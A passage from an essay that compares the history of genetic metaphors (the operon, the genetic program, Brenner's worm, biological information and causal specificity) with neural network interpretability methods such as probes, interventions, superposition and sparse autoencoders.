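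A bacterium with two sets of lactose genes corresponds to this house. Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960), in *L’opéron*, made such bacteria and found mutants that behaved like broken receivers. These mutants produced the proteins without lactose despite also having a normal operator, but only from the genes on the same piece of DNA as the mutation. The language of communications implied a part that no one had yet identified and a way to recognise it.

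The operon understandably looked like a switch that executes an instruction, because "If there is lactose, make the enzymes" describes its behaviour fairly well, and the parts that apply this rule are separate from the parts that digest the sugar. A Macmillan textbook quotes Walter Gilbert, who isolated the first repressor, as saying that the proposal "made things that were utterly dark, very simple".

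Another result made the cell seem even more like a computer. In June 1960 Jacob, Brenner and Matthew Meselson infected bacteria with a virus and found that ribosomes already present before the infection made the virus's proteins. So the ribosome was a general-purpose machine, and Jacob described the messenger as bringing it a specific "program".

The word itself did not lead to these discoveries. Peluffo notes that it is missing from the manuscript Monod dictated in 1959, which covers much of the same research. Gayon (2015), in *Enzymatic cybernetics*, finds that even "cybernetics", the study of control and communication in animals and machines, appears only in the title and in an apology for using such a fashionable term. But Monod was already comparing the cell's workings to the precise circuits of a machine. Gayon also notes that Monod's illustrations were almost all graphs of reaction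 rates before 1959, and that genetic maps and abstract diagrams of mechanisms gradually took over afterwards. Monod's methods had changed, but his new collaboration with Jacob, a geneticist, explains this at least as well as any metaphor does.

### What the program metaphor assumed

Calling gene regulation a program brought in assumptions from computing. You can copy software to another machine and run it there, so the instructions are separable from the machinery that executes them. Software also controls what the machine does, so if the program is in the genome, control is there too. And anyone who knows the language can read a program's logic, which suggests that biologists could one day read the logic of development.

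The bacterial experiments supported the first assumption quite well. A gene that entered a new cell by mating began working at the full rate without detectable delay, and the ribosomes accepted any messenger. The second assumption was already doubtful, because the regulatory gene and the operator determine how the cell responds to lactose, but the timing of the response depends on the lactose itself. The passage of Jacob's lecture reprinted in the Collège de France's *Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2012) describes genetic circuits as selecting which genes to use according to chemical signals from the cell and its environment. The third assumption was a guess, because it extrapolated from five steps in a bacterium to the development of an embryo.

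### Brenner's worm

Sydney Brenner chose an animal suited to testing the guess. In 1963, with the genetic code nearly solved, he proposed to study a nematode worm, and he soon settled on *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It is a millimetre long, eats bacteria in a dish, and grows from egg to adult in about three days. Most are hermaphrodites that fertilise their own eggs, which makes mutant strains easy to keep, and occasional males allow crosses. The worm is transparent and has very few cells, so biologists could hope to follow every one. According to Nicholson (2014), in *The machine conception of the organism in development and evolution*, Brenner wanted to connect genes with behaviour by uncovering the logical structure of the computations that the genetic program specifies.

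John Sulston and his colleagues used a microscope to watch cells divide in living worms, and drew each division. By 1983 they had the complete lineage, a family tree that runs from the fertilised egg to the 959 somatic cells (all those outside the germ line) of the adult hermaphrodite. The tree is nearly the same in every worm. It includes 131 cells that the worm makes and then kills at predictable times.

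The lineage only partly resembles a tidy program, which would probably separate the main tissues early and then run a routine for each. All twenty cells of the intestine descend from one cell in the early embryo, but the 95 muscle cells of the body wall descend from four. One of those four contributes a single muscle cell, and most of its hundreds of other descendants are skin and nerve cells. In 1984 Brenner told the journal *Science* that there was hardly a shorter way to state the rule for the lineage than to describe the lineage itself. He added that the molecular mechanisms of gene control had turned out to be rather simple and did not explain how the organism is put together.

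The fixed lineage also misleadingly suggested that each cell follows its own instructions, whatever its neighbours do. In 1987 James Priess and Nichol Thomson swapped the positions of two sister cells in the early embryo, and the worm still developed normally because each cell took on the role that went with its new position. The lineage is the same every time partly because each cell normally has the same neighbours.

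This evidence counts heavily against the idea that the program has a readable logic, but much less against the idea that the genome is in control. A long, badly organised program would also produce a fixed result that has no short description, and Brenner still thought the explanation must ultimately lie in the genes.

The worm is a closer comparison to neural networks than the operon is, though this is an inference and not a published finding. Researchers who have every weight of a trained network are in much the same position as Sulston's group in 1983. They have a complete record but no guarantee that a shorter description exists.

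The project was very successful as research. It produced the first complete cell lineage of an animal, the first nearly complete wiring diagram of a nervous system (302 neurons), and in 1998 the first genome sequence of an animal. Robert Horvitz found the genes that make the 131 cells die, and humans have similar genes. Brenner, Horvitz and Sulston shared a Nobel Prize in 2002, by which time the worm was a standard laboratory species. Researchers had collected complete data partly because they hoped to read a program in it, and the data remained useful after that hope faded.

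### Keller and Nicholson against the program

Evelyn Fox Keller pointed out that the comparison with a magnetic tape leaves open what is on the tape, since a tape can hold data as well as a program. One could equally describe DNA as data and the rest of the cell as the program that uses the data. Peluffo replies that Jacob and Monod's original "program" was distinct from the blueprints for proteins, and so was not what Keller calls data. This holds for the 1961 paper but not for the later writings, in which the program expanded to cover the whole genome. Nicholson adds that some biologists in the 1960s spoke of a "developmental program" spread through the whole egg. The phrase had almost disappeared by the 1970s and has come back in the past few decades.

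Nicholson rejects both versions, and considers the genetic one incoherent. A computer has to be built before it can run a program, but an organism would have to run the program that builds it while it is being built. This is less of a contradiction than it sounds, because a fertilised egg starts with ribosomes, membranes and enzymes. But anyone who gives this answer admits that some of what an embryo needs was never in the DNA. Nicholson gives the example of cell membranes, which the cell makes by extending existing ones. Some philosophers go further and deny that genes have any special status among the causes of development.

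His best evidence that the vocabulary matters is the fruit-fly gene *eyeless*. Its discoverers called it a "master control gene" in 1995, because activating it sets off the series of reactions that forms an eye. The philosopher Richard Burian observed that "switch gene" would have described the same result, and later work showed that several genes have to act together to start an eye. "Master control" was a stronger claim than the experiment supported. It is harder to say whether the term delayed the discovery of the other genes.

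Nicholson also borrows an argument from the philosopher John Dupré about buying bread. A friend you ask to fetch a loaf will probably bring one back, but if you give the friend a list of movements to follow (twelve paces north-west, raise hand, turn knob), something will almost certainly get in the way. Embryos usually reach the normal result despite disturbances, so development is more like the request than the list. The worm fits this argument badly, since its cells go through nearly the same divisions each time. But Nicholson does not accept regularity as evidence of a program, because by that reasoning the Earth would be programmed to orbit the sun.

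### What a mutation can show

Much of the evidence for a genetic program comes from changing a gene and seeing what goes wrong. Longo and Tendero, in *DNA, Differential Methods and the Böhm-out Technique*, doubt that anyone can infer a program this way. They start from physics, where researchers also vary one quantity and watch another. Infinitely many equations fit any finite set of measurements of a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists picked the simplest, in which pressure times volume is proportional to temperature, and about fifty years later they derived it from a general theory of moving particles. Geneticists have no such theory for inferring a gene's normal role from the effect of a mutation. It is also much harder to hold everything else constant in a cell.

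Longo and Tendero give an example from embryology. Moving certain genes that control a fly's body layout produces a deformed embryo. A change in pressure at the right moment can produce a similar deformity in an embryo with normal genes. If the first result shows that the genes contain the program for that part of the body, it is hard to see why the second doesn't show that pressure contains it too.

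As computer scientists, they also draw a comparison with programming. Nobody finds out what a program computes by altering random instructions to see what happens, and swapping two instructions may change nothing. The nearest thing in the theory of programming is the Böhm-out technique of their title, which can prove that two programs with different texts also behave differently. But it works only within an interpretation somebody has already supplied, and it does not show what either program is for.

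Longo and Tendero exaggerate a little. Programmers often disable a line to find out what it does, though it helps that they already know the language. Jacob and Monod also worked out a real mechanism from mutants, because they had a definite hypothesis and could combine mutations in cells with two sets of genes, where a broken transmitter and a broken receiver have different effects. But they still made the kind of mistake that worries Longo and Tendero. When Jacob and colleagues found mutants that had lost both the enzyme and the permease, they concluded that the mutations were in the operator. Later work placed the mutations near the start of the enzyme gene, where a fault can also reduce production from the genes further along.

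### What the program's defenders keep

Rheinberger (2023), in *Remarks on François Jacob’s Concept of Integron*, argues that Jacob saw the program as a way to keep biology from being reduced to physics and chemistry. Talk of a program let biologists ask what a structure is for and how the parts of an organism depend on one another, without appealing to a vital force. Critics have often accused molecular biologists of leaving the organism out of biology, but Rheinberger thinks Jacob did nearly the opposite.

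On this reading, Jacob had also noticed the circularity that Nicholson objects to. He wrote in 1970 that only the products of the genetic message can interpret it, so the program is inseparable from its execution. Jacob saw this as a distinctive feature of living things, not a paradox. His account describes a cell well, but it gives up the separation of software from hardware. Nicholson says any such revision removes the feature that made computers worth comparing with organisms.

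Rheinberger also distinguishes between terms that guide experiments and terms that only group phenomena. "Operon" guided experiments, which could show that it didn't apply. Biologists looked for operons in higher organisms and, in Rheinberger's account, found nothing comparable, though nematodes are a partial exception. "Program" seems to have become the second kind of term, since it is hard to think of a result that would have convinced Mayr that an organism has no genetic program.

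The version closest to being testable is the gene regulatory network, a map of which genes' products turn which other genes on or off. The lactose repressor and its operator would be one link in such a map. Eric Davidson, who studied sea urchin embryos, built maps with dozens of genes and defined development as the execution of a genetic program. Nicholson objects that the copying of genes is probabilistic, so treating them as on-off switches is an idealisation.

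This idealisation still made good predictions. In 2012 Isabelle Peter, Emmanuel Faure and Davidson turned the map for part of the sea urchin embryo into a set of on–off rules and ran them on a computer. The model predicted with good accuracy where each gene would be active in each of the first thirty hours, and it reproduced the results of experiments that had disabled particular genes. But Peter and colleagues also had to supply the changing arrangement of the cells and the time that genes take to act. Their model keeps the idea of a readable logic, at least for part of one embryo, but it doesn't compute the embryo's development from DNA alone.

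## Information: one word with several meanings, in genes and in networks

Biologists who called DNA a code or a program also said that it carries information. Watson and Crick used the phrase "genetical information" in their second paper of 1953. *Genetical information 60 years old today* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013) connects the phrase with the excitement over Claude Shannon's and Norbert Wiener's work on communication and control. Physicists, mathematicians and biologists held more and more meetings, hoping to find a new way to look at life. Nothing came of the meetings, but the idea that genes contain information somehow reached Watson and Crick.

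Biologists have since used the word in at least three senses. Interpretability researchers often write that part of a network "encodes" or "contains information about" something, and these claims are ambiguous in much the same way.

### Shannon's measure

Shannon published his theory of communication in 1948. He measured uncertainty by a quantity called entropy, in units called bits. Bartal and Jagodnik (2022), in *Progress in and Opportunities for Applying Information Theory to Computational Biology*, credit the word "bit" to John Tukey. If something has n equally likely states, its entropy is log₂ n bits, so a fair coin has 1 bit and a DNA base that is equally likely to be A, C, G or T has 2. In general the entropy is

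H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each state. Unequal probabilities lower the figure. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C).

The last term is the average uncertainty about E that remains once you know C. Suppose it rains on half of all days. If dark clouds appear on exactly those days, they carry 1 bit of information about the rain. If they are just as likely on dry days as on rainy ones, they carry none.

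The formula requires no sender, reader or purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2007) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about past climates. Scientists use that information, but the tree does not use its rings to control when it flowers. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the rain carries as much information about the clouds as the clouds do about the rain. It can't be false, because it only measures how closely two things vary together.

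### Measuring an organism in bits

Henry Quastler, a physician and radiation expert, spent several years with his colleague Sidney Dancoff trying to apply Shannon's theory to biology. According to The Information Philosopher, a conference that Quastler organised at the University of Illinois produced the first estimates of the information in a crystal, a protein, a bacterial cell and a multicellular organism. Expectations were high, and a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Information Theory in Biology* describes information as beginning to attain "comparable dignity" to energy, one of the basic tools of natural science.

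The simplest calculation for a protein assumes that each position in the chain is equally likely to hold any of twenty amino acids. Each position then contributes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so a chain of 100 has about 432 bits. One contributor, Herman Branson, worked out figures for twenty-six real proteins. But if you shuffle the amino acids of a 100-amino-acid enzyme, the new chain still has about 432 bits and almost certainly doesn't work. Biologists wanted to know what is special about the sequence that works, which Shannon's measure doesn't capture because it is based on the number of possible sequences.

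The effort continued with a second symposium, which the physicist Hubert Yockey organised in 1958. *Bacteria as computers making computers* describes it as successful but soon forgotten.

Around 1960, the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith made his own attempt to measure genes, natural selection and the form of the body in the same units. *The Concept of Information in Biology* (Maynard Smith, 2000) gives a frank account of how it failed. Genes were easy to measure, at roughly 2 bits per base. For selection, he counted the removal of half a population as 1 bit, so selecting one base takes 2 bits. At an average of twenty generations a year, selection has had enough time since the origin of the earth to set every base in the genome about ten times over. This is a decent answer to the claim that evolution has not had time to produce so much complexity, though Maynard Smith calls this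 use "perhaps trivial".

He could not measure the information in the form of the body. His idea was to compare pictures of identical twins made of black and white dots. With very small dots, the two pictures differ. Enlarging the dots until the pictures match, then counting them, gives the number of bits needed to specify whatever the twins' shared genes determine.

Three pictures with the same number of dots show the mistake: a random pattern, the *Mona Lisa* and a black circle. The random pattern needs one bit per dot. The *Mona Lisa* needs fewer, because neighbouring dots tend to match. The circle needs only a centre, a radius and a rule. Simple physical processes produce circles, so a genome may need to fix only a few reaction rates to get one. Maynard Smith concluded that the genome is a recipe, not a blueprint. How much it has to specify depends on what physical processes already do,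 and a count of dots leaves that out.

### Crick's narrower sense

Crick used the word much more modestly. In 1958 he defined information as "the precise determination of sequence", meaning the sequence of bases in DNA or RNA or of amino acids in a protein. Stotz and Griffiths, in *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information*, explain what was new about this definition. Biologists had long spoken of specificity, the way a molecule acts on one particular partner, and had come to explain it by three-dimensional shapes that fit together. Crick assumed, as in the coding problem, that only the order of the parts matters, so the same specificity could pass from DNA to RNA to protein.

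In the same paper Crick stated what he called the central dogma, that once information has passed into a protein it cannot get out again. He meant that no process in the cell uses the order of amino acids to determine the order of anything else. The claim makes sense only with his definition of information, because in Shannon's sense a protein carries plenty of information about its gene. If it contains methionine, for example, the RNA must have had AUG at that point.

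In 1998 Crick told the philosopher Gregory Morgan that "information" had been "merely a convenient shorthand for the underlying causal effect". Used this way, the word is hardly a metaphor, and a biologist could replace it with a longer phrase without losing any meaning.

### Meaning from natural selection

Crick's sense of information extends only as far as the protein's sequence. Biologists also say that genes carry information about legs, eyes and behaviour, and Maynard Smith wanted to justify this. He compared a dark cloud with a weather forecast. You can predict rain from either, but only the forecast has the form it has because it conveys that information. He thought genes were like the forecast because natural selection kept their sequences for what they do.

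Maynard Smith's main argument uses Fox and Geese, a board game in which four geese try to corner a fox. An engineer could write a string of bits that sets the geese's strategy. Or the engineer could start with random strings, use each to play against a good fox, copy the winners with a few random changes, and repeat. Someone shown only a finished string and its moves could not tell which method produced it. Nobody objects to saying that the written string contains instructions, so he sees no reason to object to saying the same of the selected one.

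Information in this sense can fail to have the effect it is supposed to have. In the 1960s, the drug thalidomide caused babies to be born with malformed limbs, even though their genes for limb development were undamaged and active. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists want to say that these genes carried a message that the embryo was unable to use. Shannon's theory cannot describe this failure because it has no concept of what a message is supposed to do.

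Maynard Smith also required a receiver that has evolved to respond. When researchers activated the mouse version of *eyeless*, the so-called master control gene, in a fruit fly's developing leg, a fly's eye grew there. Maynard Smith describes the gene as sending the signal "make an eye here", because other genes have evolved sequences that respond to its product. An enzyme that breaks down a sugar may be useful, but it has no such receiver, so on his account it carries no information.

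### Griffiths and the parity argument

In *Genetic Information*, Paul Griffiths (2000) called the idea of genetic information "a metaphor in search of a theory". He argued that Maynard Smith's sense of "information" also applies to many causes of development other than genes, and that Maynard Smith had not shown that developmental biology is about information in that sense.

The charge belongs to a wider case known as the parity argument. Its supporters accept that genes are indispensable to development, but they point out that many other things are too, and they see no reason to say that only genes instruct or control it. They are plainly right if "information" is used in Shannon's sense. Maynard Smith himself gives the example that a gene for short limbs carries information about a child's growth, and so does poor nutrition. If you grow genetically identical seeds in different soils, the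 soil carries all the available information about which plants will be tall.

Supporters also say the word does harm. If genes provide information and everything else is mere material, a gene's message seems to stay the same whatever happens around it. Griffiths's example is a "gay gene", which would count as an instruction to be gay even in a person who is straight because of other factors. The supporters worry that people who agree that context matters still slip into treating genes as the cause and the rest as background. This is plausible, but the encyclopedia entry presents it as an argument about how people tend to reason, not as a measured effect.

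Some who replied to Maynard Smith kept his appeal to selection and tried to specify which selected things count as carrying information. Having a function can't be enough, since legs are for walking but don't represent walking. Kim Sterelny and two colleagues proposed counting anything that selection has shaped to play a role in development, whether or not it is a gene. This awkwardly excludes prolactin, a hormone that rises in pregnancy and prompts the breasts to make milk, because its function isn't specifically developmental. Nicholas Shea counts only what selection has shaped to make offspring resemble their parents. That includes genes and probably some of the chemical marks on them, but not a seabird's burrow, which keeps the egg at a steady temperature but didn't evolve to produce that resemblance.

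Stotz and Griffiths object to this approach for two reasons. If a gene's information depends on its history, two physically identical genes with different histories contain different information but have the same effects in a cell, so the information isn't causing anything. And a new mutation carries no information about the trait it produces until selection has acted on it, but selection can't act unless heredity already works. These are good reasons not to treat selected meaning as a cause of development. It could still help explain why the organism has that gene, and Stotz and Griffiths allow it roughly this role.

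### Causal specificity

A better reply to the parity argument is that genes give finer control than most other causes. Polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, is just as necessary as the DNA. But changing the amount of polymerase changes only how fast the cell makes RNA, while changing the DNA changes which RNA it makes. The philosopher James Woodward calls this finer control causal specificity.

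Griffiths, Stotz and their collaborators turned the idea into a formula. Causal specificity is mutual information computed over interventions on the cause:

I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ).

The hat means that an experimenter sets the value of C rather than observing it. A barometer reading carries a lot of information about tomorrow's weather, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the needle's causal specificity for the weather is zero.

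Suppose a dial has four settings, each producing a different colour of light, and an experimenter picks one at random with equal probability. Before you know the setting, the uncertainty about the colour is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once you know the setting, no uncertainty remains, so the specificity is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If two of the settings produced the same colour, the specificity would fall to 1.5 bits. An on/off switch provides at most 1 bit, and only 0.47 bits if it is on 90% of the time.

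The result therefore depends on how often the cause takes each value. Stotz and Griffiths suggest spreading the probabilities as evenly as possible across these values to measure how much control the cause offers, and using the actual frequencies to measure how much of the observed variation it explains.

This choice determines whether DNA or another cause counts as more specific. A fruit-fly gene called *DSCAM*, active mainly in nerve cells, has many interchangeable segments. Through splicing, the cutting and rejoining of the RNA copy, the fly can make 38,016 versions of the protein. In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, Weber goes through a calculation by Griffiths and his collaborators for the nerve cells in one fly's brain. If the versions are equally likely, splicing has a specificity of log₂ 38,016 = 15.2 bits. The DNA has 0 bits, because it is the same in every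 cell and so can't account for any difference between them. In humans, who have two such genes with three versions each, splicing has 1.6 bits and DNA has 1.

Marcel Weber thinks this is the wrong comparison. The versions are unlikely to be equally common in any real fly, and a figure based on the variation in one population is a poor guide to the next. He would count the changes that could occur naturally without disrupting the rest of the organism. These include mutations in the DNA but not redesigned splicing enzymes, which would no longer recognise the short sequences that mark where to cut, so splicing would stop. By this measure, DNA has many possible changes available and splicing has none. Eight freely varying bases have 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences, or 16 bits, which is more than all the splicing of *DSCAM* provides.

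Weber's rule for deciding which changes to count is sensible, but it doesn't make the zero wrong. The DNA explains none of the difference between the proteins that two nerve cells in the same fly make, though it matters a lot to what could make the protein different in another fly. We can't say which of the two causes contains more information without naming a range of changes.

Beckett Sterner's *The Practical Value of Biological Information for Research* (2014) proposes a way to use the word "information" before philosophers settle their dispute over it. Carl Bergstrom and Martin Rosvall had defined biological information by how well a system is built to transmit it, leaving out what any message means. One critic compared this to studying a library's catalogue when readers care about the books. Sterner replies that the critic assumes we can already read. He thinks biologists are more like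 anthropologists from Mars who don't yet know what language is and would do well to find the libraries first. He recommends listing conditions that anything meaningful must satisfy, starting with causal specificity, and using them to collect cases worth studying.

### What a probe measures

Someone looking at the activations of a large language model, a network trained to predict text, is in a similar position to Sterner's Martian. The network's neurons are arranged in layers, each taking input from the layers before it. Researchers regularly report, usually based on evidence from a probe, that some layer encodes a property of the text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

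To train a probe, researchers run a few thousand sentences through the network and record the layer's activations for each. They label each sentence "singular" or "plural" according to its subject, then train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations, without changing the network's weights. They then test the classifier on new sentences. If half the sentences are plural, the label contains 1 bit of information. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time leaves at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about whether the subject is singular or plural.

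This is information in Shannon's sense, and something like the parity argument applies to it. The network computes the layer's activations from the sentence, and computation can't add information about the sentence, so the raw text carries at least as much as any layer. A powerful enough classifier could find the subject's number in the text without the network. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues raised this objection to probing in 2020. A successful probe can still show that the property is easy to read from the activations. For this reason, many researchers use linear probes, which only compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold.

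Even a simple probe might learn part of a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. If the real task is to identify each word's part of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang subtract a probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one. In their tests on ELMo, an early language model, more complicated probes did well on both tasks. Linear probes were about as accurate on parts of speech but much worse at memorising, so their success was better evidence about what ELMo encodes.

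Control tasks test whether a probe's accuracy comes from information in the activations or from the probe's own learning. They don't test whether the network uses that information. The activations could carry information that the network doesn't use, just as tree rings record a tree's age without the tree using that record.

### Decodable but unused

Neuron D in the circuit for thin dark lines was like this, since it matched A exactly but had no connection to C. A second toy network lets us measure the difference in bits. It chooses between "is" and "are", and half of its sentences have plural subjects. In one layer, neurons F and G both output 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. The output neuron multiplies F by 2 and G by 0, then subtracts 1, and the network writes "are" if the total is positive.

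A probe on either F or G is right every time, so it recovers 1 bit about the subject. G also carries 1 bit about the verb the network will write. But if we set G by tossing a coin for each sentence, the network still writes "are" half the time, so the uncertainty about the verb is 1 bit. Knowing how the coin landed doesn't help predict the verb, so the remaining uncertainty is also 1 bit, and G's causal specificity is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If we set F by coin toss instead, the coin determines the verb, so F's causal specificity is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

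Finding no effect isn't always conclusive either. If the output neuron is changed to add F and G and subtract 0.5, forcing G to 0 still makes no difference, because F alone is enough to produce "are". But forcing G to 1 makes the network write "are" after singular subjects. If a coin flip sets G, the network writes "are" three-quarters of the time, and the specificity is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. A researcher who only silenced G would miss this effect. But F and G always agree when the network runs normally, so the effect appears only in a state that the experimenter has created. Weber's rule about natural changes in cells was meant for a similar difficulty, and it would be reasonable to ask for an equivalent rule here.

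Real networks are likely to carry information they don't use, because training reduces error and unused information need not cause any. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which properties such as verb tense could not help. Probes could still recover those properties. The same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy at reading a property poorly predicted how much removing that property hurt BERT's performance.

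AxBench, a set of tests that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, compares the two kinds of evidence more directly. Using two of Google's Gemma 2 models, they tested how well a range of methods could detect a given concept in a text and make the model write about that concept by changing its activations. Linear probes were among the best methods at detection and among the worst at control. This doesn't show that the models made no use of the concepts, because a cruder method, which subtracts the average activations without the concept from the average with it, detected concepts about as well and was better at control. Apparently, the direction that best separates two sets of texts is not the one that most affects the rest of the network.

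Information can also be readable from a network that does not use it. In March 2025 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues asked three language models factual questions and trained a linear classifier on their activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier ranked the answers better than the models' output probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40 per cent. For some questions it ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. "Readable" would be a safer word, because the classifier learned from labelled answers how to combine the activations, and the model may have no such procedure.

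### When a network represents something

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding argued for stricter conditions. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. A probe tests the first condition. To test the second, a researcher removes the information and checks whether performance suffers. To test the third, the researcher changes the activations to indicate the wrong value and checks whether the network behaves as if that value were correct. In the first version of the "is" or "are" network, F passes all three tests, while G passes only the first. Setting F to 0 when the subject is "the keys" makes the network write "is".

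Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set a stricter standard for saying that a language model has beliefs. They also ask that the model use the representations, but add that the supposed beliefs should be accurate, consistent with one another, and represented in the same way across different subjects. If a probe works on statements about cities but fails on statements about chemistry, the representation it found would not meet the last condition.

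The requirement that error be possible also separates Maynard Smith's sense of information from Shannon's. Maynard Smith requires a receiver too, and G fails because nothing in the network has been shaped to respond to it. By contrast, training gave F a weight of 2 because that weight reduced mistakes, much as selection kept the winning strings in Fox and Geese. Stotz and Griffiths's objection also carries over, because a network that had the same weights by luck would write the same verbs.

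For most purposes, then, interpretability researchers can rely on interventions and ignore a network's training history. They need that history, or some other standard, only to decide what counts as a mistake. If the training text were full of sentences like "the keys is on the table", a network that wrote "is" would be making a mistake by the rules of English but not by the standard of its training.

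## Cells and features: choosing the basic unit of a network

Biologists can usually see where one cell stops and the next begins, but interpretability researchers had to decide what to count as the unit of a network. Their best-known early answer was modeled on cell theory. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying networks much as cell biologists and neuroscientists study their subjects, by spending thousands of hours tracing single neurons and their connections. Most of its examples come from InceptionV1, a network that Google trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories.

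### Three claims about cells and three about networks

Olah and colleagues start from three claims that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839: that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things; that it exists both as a distinct entity and as a building block of organisms; and that cells form freely, as crystals do. The first two claims have lasted, but the third was "horribly wrong". Schwann thought new cells condense out of a formless fluid. In the 1850s Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow argued that a cell comes only from the division of another cell, and biologists came to agree.

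Olah and colleagues made three corresponding claims about networks: features are the fundamental unit and correspond to directions in activation space, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative, and cited Schwann's mistake to argue that a strong claim can be worth stating even if it proves false.

The first claim led researchers to examine a network neuron by neuron and ask what property of the image each one detects. In an early layer of InceptionV1, they found families of curve detectors, which respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each member tuned to a different orientation. They also found neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. Nobody had predicted these, but they make sense as a way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background.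 A researcher who didn't expect single neurons to mean anything would probably have missed them.

The second claim was that researchers should read the weights between features. A curve detector gets much of its input from cruder curve detectors in the layer before. The weights between two such neurons form a 5 × 5 grid, and the positive ones lie along a curve. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights by hand to follow this pattern, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. This is better evidence than a list of images that activate a neuron, because it tests an account of how the neuron works.

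### One neuron and six questions

Neuron 4e:55 did not fit so well as a basic unit, because it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues examined it with feature visualisation, which starts from a meaningless image and changes it step by step to raise a neuron's activation. The resulting images had whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The researchers concluded that the neuron was not detecting a subtle property shared by cats and cars. They called polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things as this one does, a major challenge to their programme.

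A year later, in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah (2021) collected a set of biological comparisons and warned readers to take them with a big grain of salt. The comparisons differ on which part of a network corresponds to which part of an organism. The mappings below are from Olah's note, and the questions about neuron 4e:55 are inferences from them.

| Mapping | What the neuron becomes | Question about it |
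|---|---|---|
| Model as brain | A nerve cell | Do brains have cells that respond to the same images? |
| Weights as DNA | One of many cells with the same DNA | What does it do at each place in the image where the network reuses its weights? |
| Weights as body | A small part that an anatomist finds | What larger structure does it belong to? |
| Neurons as genes | A gene with several unrelated effects | What does it change in later layers when it responds to a cat, and when it responds to a car? |
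| Features as genes | A carrier of two genes | Did each response lower the error enough for training to keep it? |
| Features as species | A habitat that two species share | Would each feature get its own neuron in a larger network? |

The question about species and the question about gene effects call for different experiments. You could answer the first by training the same network in several sizes, and the second by changing the neuron's output. Feature visualisation answers neither, since it only shows what activates the neuron. Biologists call a gene with several unrelated effects pleiotropic, and Olah thought the likeness between such genes and polysemantic neurons might offer lessons. One lesson, which is not in his note, is to look at what a neuron does as well as what activates it.

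The evolutionary mappings also assume that we already know where one unit ends. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began by treating circuits as "units of selection" that compete during training, but came to think that this takes for granted the hardest part, which is defining what a circuit is.

### Superposition

Olah and colleagues proposed that polysemantic neurons let a network save space, and called this superposition. One middle layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, using windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no pure car detector. Instead, the car neuron feeds several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They reasoned that if cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, later layers can still distinguish them, so the network needs no separate neuron for cars.

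A small example shows how it could work. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to store three features. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree: (−0.5, −0.87)

A neuron in the next layer detects a feature by using the two numbers for that feature as its weights. A picture of a cat gives activations of (1, 0). The weighted sums are then 1 for cat and −0.5 for both car and tree, so only the cat detector is active. If the picture shows a cat and a car, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the cat and car detectors each output about 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme fits three features into two neurons, but it produces errors when features occur together.

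The first of the two neurons responds to all three features, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. In the simplest, two neurons store two features along the diagonals, (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has as many neurons as features and the features don't interfere. The cat-and-car neuron alone was therefore weak evidence for superposition, and the argument depended heavily on the car circuit.

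### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie along directions that don't match the neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this for a small language model by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the language model's activations.

1. They run text through the language model and record the activations of one layer, a list of numbers x.
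2. An encoder turns x into a longer list f, with one number for each item in a dictionary. Each number is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with negative totals set to zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild x. Each dictionary item i has a direction dᵢ of length 1, and the reconstruction is x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where b is a constant list.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the average of this loss:

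L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of dictionary items, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the second term, the autoencoder could represent every activation as a mixture of many items.

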